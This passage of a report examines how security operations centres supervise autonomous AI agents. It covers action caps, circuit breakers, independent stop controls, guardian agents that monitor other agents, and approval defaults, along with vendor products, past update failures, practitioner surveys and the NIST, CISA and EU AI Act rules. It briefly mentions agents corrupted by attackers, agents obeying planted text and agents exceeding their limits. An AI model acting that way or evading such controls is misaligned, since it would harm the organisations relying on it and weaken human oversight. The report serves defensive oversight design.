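Limits on single actions don't prevent an agent from taking too many actions. Suppose a company installs a new program on 4,000 laptops and the agent mistakes it for malware. If isolating a laptop costs $500, isolating all of them would cost $2 million, and probably more, because a help desk that can release 20 laptops an hour would need 200 hours to release them all. If the agent were capped at 20 laptops, the mistake would cost $10,000.

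The cap would also delay containment if real ransomware had reached 200 laptops. So when the agent reaches the cap, it should page an analyst who can raise it for that incident with one decision. The analyst then only has to judge whether the 20 isolations share a harmless cause, which is easier than approving 200 requests.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for agents that manage Kubernetes (a system for running applications on many machines), caps the number of changes each agent can make in a given period. A "circuit breaker" passes the incident to a person if the agent repeatedly fails to fix the same object, or if a change doesn't improve the signal that prompted it. Each approval covers one exact command and expires, so an agent approved to isolate a laptop can't use that approval to isolate a server.

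The SOC also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling AI agents' actions, recommends treating silence as a refusal. It also limits the number of pending actions and refuses any beyond that limit. Refusing by default is sensible when an agent asks to delete a database, because the database is safe while the request is pending.

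Treating silence as a refusal lets a possible attack continue, so the default for containment should depend on the action and on how much longer an answer will take. Suppose 20 minutes have passed without an answer about the payment server, and the next person on call needs another 30 minutes to respond. The damage already done no longer affects the choice, but waiting another 30 minutes would cost 0.7 × 30 × $5,000, or $105,000, on average. This exceeds the $90,000 expected cost of acting, so the agent should isolate the server now. However, it should never wipe a disk unless someone approves.

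A SOC can also choose a milder default, such as having the agent block the server's connections to unfamiliar addresses rather than disconnect it completely. Customers could then still pay, while an attacker would have more trouble getting data out.

### A stop control outside the agent

If an agent starts isolating the wrong computers, someone has to be able to stop it without relying on the agent itself. Ghanem argues that an attacker who has corrupted a model has also compromised every check that relies on it, so the authority to halt the model must not depend on the model. An independent program can trigger the halt automatically, but a person has to set its thresholds and be accountable for them.

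Microsoft is developing Guardian Agents, which monitor other AI agents and restrict their access when they behave riskily (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray*). A guardian built on a model similar to that of the agent it monitors might misread the same evidence, so it would be safer to combine it with a simple control, such as a switch that disables the account the agent uses to send commands.

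Kang and colleagues require at least two independent ways to halt an agent, because the agent could have isolated the server or blocked the account that the operator needs to use one of them. They also want SOCs to rehearse restoring systems, and to suspend the agent's authority to act if a rehearsal fails or takes too long.

Halting the agent doesn't release the computers it has isolated. Releasing all of them automatically would be risky, because some may be under an attacker's control. The SOC needs a list of the agent's recent actions, kept outside the agent, so that analysts can start with the systems whose isolation is doing the most harm.

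### How deployed products draw the lines

Microsoft Defender already contains attacks without waiting for human approval. Its automatic attack disruption feature combines signals from computers, accounts, email and applications into one incident, identifies the assets the attacker controls, and blocks them. Microsoft says the feature uses a collection of specialized models, including small language models, but does not describe an agent that chooses its own queries.

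The product limits the harm from a mistake in several ways. It can stop an account from reaching other protected computers without disabling the account. On critical systems, it blocks only specific kinds of traffic to avoid disrupting work. Full isolation of a device, which is still in preview, has a time limit. The security team can undo every automatic action. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, an analyst releases a user or device by selecting it in the incident graph.

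Microsoft says it maintains a "confidence level" of at least 99% for containment, meaning the precision of its detectors in customers' systems. The company produces this figure itself, relying partly on machine learning to tell real attacks from false alarms. It first runs new detectors in audit mode, where they take no action, and then releases them gradually.

If the detectors were 99% precise on the payment server, isolating it at once would clearly be right, because the expected cost of a wrongful isolation would be $3,000, compared with $99,000 for a 20-minute wait. Administrators can exclude users, devices and addresses from automatic action, but Microsoft advises against it because exclusions weaken the protection. That advice is sound where the detectors are 99% precise. But precision on one company's unusual server can be much lower than the average over many customers, and at 70%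 precision, excluding the server would be justified.

Blackpoint Cyber, a security company that serves managed service providers, released an agent in July 2026 that contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution* (Fairfield, 2026) reports that these threats include stolen access tokens and impossible travel, so the agent could handle the logins from Norway and Brazil.

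Even blocking a single account needs a threshold. Suppose an attacker in one mailbox does $50 of damage a minute and a needless block costs $500. If approval takes 20 minutes, waiting for it during an attack allows $1,000 of damage, so the agent should block the account without approval only if the chance of an attack exceeds one in three. Most impossible-travel alerts wouldn't reach that level without further evidence.

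Blackpoint says its agent can contain an attack in "as little as 21 seconds", which is a best case, not an average. The company trained the agent on years of analysts' decisions, then for months let it only make recommendations, which analysts compared with what they would have done. That is a sensible way to start, although analysts who see a recommendation first tend to agree with it. The chief executive, Gagan Singh, told Fairfield that time to containment was the only measure that ultimately mattered. An agent that immediately blocked every account would score perfectly on that measure, and the coverage gives no rate of wrongful blocks.

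There appears to be no well-documented public case from 2025 or 2026 in which a security agent contained the wrong system or waited too long for approval. This is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because companies have little reason to publicize them and a wrongly blocked account may be handled as an ordinary help-desk ticket. Well-documented failures of conventional security software show how a faulty automatic action can spread.

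### The shortcuts that Defender deleted

On January 13, 2023, Microsoft released a Defender update with an error in one rule. The rule was supposed to stop macros in Office documents from calling Windows functions directly, a common malware technique. Woodgate (2023) explains in Microsoft's *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* that the faulty logic matched harmless files and deleted them. Most were shortcuts that people use to open programs.

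The error affected only customers who had the rule in block mode. In audit mode, Defender recorded matches without deleting anything, and Microsoft initially advised customers to switch to that mode. Switching stopped further deletions and still let administrators see what the rule was matching.

Microsoft soon corrected the rule, but the correction didn't restore the shortcuts. The company had to write recovery scripts, which recreated start menu links for many but not all of the affected programs. It was still publishing improved instructions on January 23. Later versions of the scripts also recovered files from Windows backup copies where these existed. Because Defender had logged its actions, Microsoft could supply queries that listed the affected files and computers.

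### The update that crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's failure on July 19, 2024 was faster and far more disruptive. The company's sensor, which runs on customers' computers, regularly receives small files that describe new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Windows computers that had received the file crashed.

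CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that was defined with 21 fields, although the sensor supplied only 20 values. For months this did no harm, because the rules of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never had to read it. Then one of the new rules required a specific value there, and the sensor tried to read a value that didn't exist. Because part of the sensor runs at the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

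Several checks could have caught this. The automated tests also accepted anything in the last field, so they never tested it. A program that validated new rules assumed that the sensor would supply all 21 values. CrowdStrike had released four rules of this type without trouble after a successful stress test in March, and it cites these successes as one reason it trusted the new ones.

CrowdStrike already released its sensor software in stages, first inside the company and then to early adopters. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The small files had neither protection, because the company treated them as configuration data instead of code.

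Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but it didn't repair those that had crashed. On July 29, ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again. CrowdStrike added checks on the number of values, tests of every field, and a test that runs each new rule in the system that interprets it. It also began releasing these files in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

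### What carries over to learned updates

Neither failure involved an AI agent, but an agent's lessons and stored cases resemble CrowdStrike's small files. They look like data and arrive often, but they can change what the system does as much as new code can. A SOC that tests every new model but lets lessons take effect immediately would repeat CrowdStrike's mistake.

A good record can also mislead. The four successful rules had worked because none of them used the defective field. Similarly, the success of 50 lessons about emails is little evidence that the first lesson that leads an agent to isolate servers will work. The SOC has to test the new lesson on cases where it changes the agent's action, including some where the agent should do nothing.

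Rollback is of limited use for containment because it restores the agent but not the systems the agent changed. The agent may return to its earlier version within minutes, while analysts spend days restoring what it disconnected or deleted. Before the SOC allows an action, it therefore needs a tested way to reverse that action's effects, separate from rollback.

Some of CrowdStrike's remedies don't transfer easily to agents that learn. A program can reject a rule that needs 21 values when there are only 20, but no simple check can establish that a lesson written in plain English is safe. Ordinary software can still enforce limits whatever the agent has learned, for example by refusing to isolate the last DNS server or more than 20 laptops. Ghanem would also reserve some decisions for the accountable owner, including whether to change the action envelope or retrain the model.

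Staged release has a similar weakness. A crash shows up on the first few computers updated, but a bad lesson about payment servers has no effect until an alert involves one, which may be long after the SOC has approved the lesson for general use. After an update, the agent could go back to recommending each affected type of containment, instead of carrying it out, until it has handled enough relevant cases, real or simulated.

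Human approval of updates won't help much if the approver is in a hurry. In November 2026, outages hit several large banks and an internal communications system at the US National Security Agency. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to badly implemented security patches, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). AI tools had found so many vulnerabilities that staff were rushing out fixes without always testing them fully. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini, "The person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches."

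Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance disagreed that this was a failure of implementation and compared the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. Even so, an approver can weigh the disruption only if the request describes it. A request to isolate the payment server should include the services that depend on it, the estimated cost of an outage and how long restoration took in the last rehearsal.

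## What security teams report and what official guidance asks

People who work in SOCs also worry about careless approvals. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them at 17 organizations, mostly in Western Europe: seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red teamers and six managers. All had used language models. Their main fear was that colleagues would come to trust a model's output and miss an attack. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," said one chief information security officer (CISO), referring to false alarms, the usual complaint in earlier studies of SOCs, as ghosts.

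### What practitioners said and did

The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026 and lasted 79 minutes on average. Participants listed possible uses for language models, drew their ideal workflow and argued against it. They then rated five risks that the researchers had chosen: hallucination, bias, model drift, data leakage and over-reliance. Over-reliance was rated highest in almost every interview. Many participants also brought up attacks on the model itself, such as planted instructions, without being asked. The researchers' list did not include these attacks, and over-reliance might not have come first if it had.

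Most participants attributed over-reliance on AI to human factors such as time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine shares the decision. A few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. One SOC manager predicted that people would skip a review because the tool had worked so far, "and then they skip it again and again." These accounts fit the automation bias measured in experiments, but the interviews can't show how often it happens.

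Most participants wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people, which agrees with the cost rule when a missed attack does serious harm. Some participants thought that only experts could reliably find a model's mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that models help junior staff most.

People often did not use the safeguards they recommended. Nearly everyone suggested having the model look up relevant documents before answering, but only one person reported doing this. The lack of local knowledge causes practical problems. For example, one manager's model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft because it had no information about the backup schedule.

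Thurner and colleagues describe a company with more than 150,000 employees that uses a language model to triage impossible-travel alerts, like the one about the logins from Norway and Brazil. They give no error rate, so the example doesn't show how well the triage works.

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which two doctoral students spent six months observing work in a multinational company's SOC and building three tools with its staff. One wrote log queries, one drafted reports on the causes of incidents, and one looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the security platform. The 18 participants included the CISO and the SOC director.

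Analysts disliked the first query tool, which relied mainly on examples from the vendor's website. They used it more after the researchers added examples from the analysts' own work. They treated the tools' output as provisional, checking whether they could understand it, whether it was consistent, and whether verifying it took more time than it saved.

That is encouraging, but these tools were assistants that analysts chose to consult, and the study didn't measure how many errors they caught. One new recruit said of the report tool, "I start my investigation with this to get an approach." Experiments suggest that inexperienced people who see the machine's account first are especially likely to adopt its mistakes.

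The query tool also shows how easily a learning loop can arise. When analysts pasted in log entries, the tool stored the text and could retrieve it for later queries. Even a simple assistant therefore needs controls on its memory.

### What the surveys measured

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on a survey of 536 IT and security professionals whose organizations used AI or planned to. About one in ten was a SOC analyst. The SANS Institute, a security training company, asked how often an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction in the past year. In response, 32% said never, 23% said one to five times, 20% said six to ten, and 22% said more than ten.

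A team that answered "never" may have a good tool, or it may not have discovered the tool's mistakes. Only 25% of respondents tracked recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught, while 45% tracked savings in time and cost. Most of these teams apparently don't measure how many threats their AI misses.

The share of respondents reporting significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026. Active use also rose, from 50% to 78%, so more people had a chance to see the tools fail, and the increase in reported shortcomings doesn't show that the tools got worse.

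The answers also vary by role. SANS put the same question about governance to 57 senior leaders, and 50% said their organization had a formal program for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. In a survey by the security company Darktrace, 18% of executives and 9% of threat analysts said AI could act independently in their SOC.

Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* reports that 57% of teams running AI in the SOC require human review of every verdict, and that "only 30% auto-execute even low-risk actions". The primary source for both figures, which vendors like to quote, is Kohgadai (2026), *State of AI in the SOC 2026*. Kohgadai is a marketing director at Prophet Security, which sells an AI platform for SOCs. According to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026), Prophet Security commissioned the survey from the research firm ViB.

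ViB surveyed 250 people, but both figures cover only the 40% who already ran AI, or about 100 teams. Even if those teams were a random sample, the 57% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The 30% also leaves out the teams that automate more than low-risk actions:

| What the AI may do | Share of teams using AI |
|---|---|
| Triage alerts with read-only access | 13% |
| Recommend actions that a person carries out | 44% |
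| Carry out low-risk actions | 30% |
| Carry out medium-risk actions as well | 13% |

These shares add up to 100%, so 43% of the teams apparently automate at least low-risk actions. By contrast, in the full sample of Darktrace's survey, 14% of SOCs let AI act independently and 70% require human approval. The wording may explain much of the difference, since a team that lets AI quarantine an email might not describe the AI's autonomy as "high".

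Teams could give more than one answer about how they check verdicts: 57% review every one, 40% have senior analysts check a sample, 32% use labeled data or mock attacks, and 19% rely on the vendor's accuracy figures. The 57% would include both teams that investigate every alert from scratch and teams that click "approve" after two seconds.

Surveys of this kind can't show whether the verdicts were right, because respondents can't report attacks that nobody noticed. The sponsors' interests also matter. In a survey of 500 security professionals that Rapid7 commissioned, 97% reported positive outcomes from AI (Rapid7, *AI is Working in the SOC*, 2026). This is consistent with the 63% who reported shortcomings in the SANS survey, because a useful tool can still fail, but the two headlines give opposite impressions. The SANS survey also has commercial ties. SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 corporate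 sponsors, and Bromiley works at Prophet Security.

### Approving each step or setting limits

Practitioners disagree about how to supervise an agent that can act. Some want a person to approve every consequential step. Others would set limits in advance and have people monitor the agent and intervene when necessary.

The argument for approval is largely about accountability. A CISO interviewed by Thurner and colleagues asked who would be responsible if a model's mistake let ransomware encrypt a customer's data, and said the customer wouldn't "care about fancy tech". One analyst's SOC already requires at least two people to approve a new playbook, and an engineer at another organization wanted an analyst to review every assessment by a model. An approver may also know something that isn't in the logs, such as a migration planned for that night.

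The objections to human confirmation concern time and volume. A post from the Cloud Security Alliance argues that it delays the response, adds to analysts' mental load and leaves gaps when nobody is available. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) adds that companies will soon deploy thousands of agents.

Kohgadai reports that the median organization receives about 100 alerts a day and that the median investigation takes about 45 minutes. At that pace, investigating every alert would take 75 hours a day, or more than nine analysts working eight-hour shifts with no breaks. Kohgadai also reports that organizations leave 28% of their alerts uninvestigated on average, so without an agent those alerts would get no verdict.

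Delay also matters. The median alert waits 23 minutes before an analyst picks it up. Kohgadai cites a CrowdStrike estimate that criminals take 29 minutes on average to move from the first compromised system to another. One analyst in the interviews considered delay riskier than a mistake by the model, at least for blocking accounts, because an administrator can unlock an account the next day.

Opponents add that approval becomes a formality. The manager who expected colleagues to skip reviews was describing this problem, and Vectra AI mentions a poster from the DEF CON security conference on measuring how often people rubber-stamp agents' requests.

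Supporters of approval can reply that few of an agent's steps are consequential. A SOC with 100 alerts a day might need to approve only two or three containment actions, leaving time to examine each one. It can also test its approvers by planting bad requests. If they approve 12 of 20, approval is stopping only 40% of the agent's mistakes of that kind, and the SOC can change how it presents requests or who handles them.

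Supporters of preset limits can argue that people still make the decision, but earlier and under better conditions. A manager who sets a limit on isolating payment servers can consult the people who run them, while someone woken at 3 a.m. has to decide within minutes. The person who set the limit remains accountable for it. Limits can also make an agent less autonomous. Vectra AI quotes engineers at a large online platform who "abandoned unconstrained agent autonomy" for a more bounded design.

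Each reply has a weakness. Approvers who know tests are coming may pay more attention for a while and then relax. Preset limits cover only the situations someone foresaw, and supervisors can intervene only if they notice a problem in time.

The two sides are often thinking of different decisions. Requiring a person's approval makes sense before an agent isolates a payment server, while a preset limit suits isolating laptops. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley similarly recommends "verifying in proportion to what being wrong costs you."

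Closing alerts is harder for both sides. Approving every closure saves no work, and a limit on containment doesn't apply to closures. Supporters of limits therefore have to explain how they will find wrong closures, and teams that review every verdict need to measure whether their reviews find any.

### Voluntary guidance from NIST, CISA and their partners

The guidance from the United States and its allies doesn't settle this dispute. None of the texts below binds private companies by itself, though a contract or regulator could require a company to follow one.

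The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current version of its incident-response guide, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, in April 2025. It follows the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and contains no separate rules for AI agents.

NIST is also adapting that framework to AI. It released a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) on December 16, 2025, took comments until January 30, 2026, and planned a fuller draft for 2026. The Profile covers both the use of AI for defense and the security of AI systems. The project page now calls it the *Cyber SI Profile*, with SI standing for "super intelligence", and gives its status as "Reviewing Comments". KPMG (2026) notes that regulators may come to use it as a benchmark even though it is voluntary.

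The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) co-wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the guidance on AI agents described earlier. In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment, such as pumps and power stations.

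| Text | Escalation | Updates | Records | Left to the SOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's incident-response guide | Escalate incidents as needed | Assess the risk of changes and track them | Record investigators' actions and protect the records from tampering | When an alert needs a person |
| NIST's draft Profile | The framework's general outcomes, with considerations for AI | The same | The same | Most details, until NIST finishes it |
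| Joint guidance on agents | Human approval for high-impact actions | Versioning and rollback | Logs, with a warning that their volume can hide problems | Which actions count as high-impact |
| Guidance on industrial systems | People remain responsible for safety decisions | Testing before use and monitoring for drift | Monitoring of the AI's inputs and outputs | How quickly a person must be able to step in |

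The phrase "as needed" leaves the SOC to decide when to escalate, which is the hardest question. NIST's outcome on escalation also applies to incidents, and an alert that an agent wrongly closes is never treated as one. A SOC could follow the guide after each escalation and still have no control over which alerts its agent closes.

The joint guidance on agents is more specific, but a team listing its high-impact actions will probably include isolating servers and deleting data, and may leave out closing an alert.

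The guidance on industrial systems is more cautious because isolating the wrong controller could stop a pump. The agencies therefore also want operators to have a safe way to keep the equipment running, or shut it down, when the AI fails.

The newest American guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), concerns agents that break their limits. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them. The practices include keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. The document defines an incident as a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to take. This would exclude cases where an agent obeyed text planted by an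 attacker, and probably cases where it closed an alert by mistake.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, and its strictest duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, oversight has to suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. A provider could therefore justify either having a person approve each decision or letting the system act within preset limits under supervision.

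Under Article 15, if a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, the provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. Elastic's stored cases pose a very similar risk, because an agent's mistaken summary can become evidence in a later investigation.

The Act doesn't specify whether an agent "continues to learn" if its model stays fixed while its memory grows. Such an agent arguably does, because a recital (part of the law's introduction) describes adaptiveness as the ability to change while in use. But a provider could argue that looking up an old case is no different from searching a database.

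The Act also gives providers some flexibility on updates. A substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system complies, but a change to a learning system doesn't count as substantial if the provider planned and documented it at the first assessment. The provider might be able to describe the whole process of adding lessons in advance, so that no single lesson would require a new assessment.

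High-risk systems must log events automatically, and the organizations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. A SOC may need to keep them longer, because the first sign that an alert was wrongly closed can appear after six months.

Most SOC agents probably fall outside these rules. The closest category on the Act's list of high-risk uses covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. But under Recital 55, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. An agent that only triages security alerts at a power company is therefore probably not high-risk, though recitals only guide how a law is interpreted and don't create rules themselves.

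Because of the word "solely", the exclusion may not apply to an agent that watches for attacks but also has another job, such as adjusting equipment to prevent accidents. Another category covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate employees' performance and behavior. An agent that scores employees as possible insider threats might belong there, while one that looks up an employee's usual login locations to investigate an alert probably wouldn't.

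The Act's duties for listed high-risk uses were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027. On that timetable, Articles 12, 14 and 15 don't yet bind anyone, even the provider of a high-risk agent. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025 and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but neither set of rules determines how a SOC supervises its agent.

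A SOC can still use the two articles when it negotiates with a vendor. It could require a stop control that works without the vendor's help, logs that the SOC can export, and a written explanation of how the vendor prevents the agent's own verdicts from entering its memory as facts.
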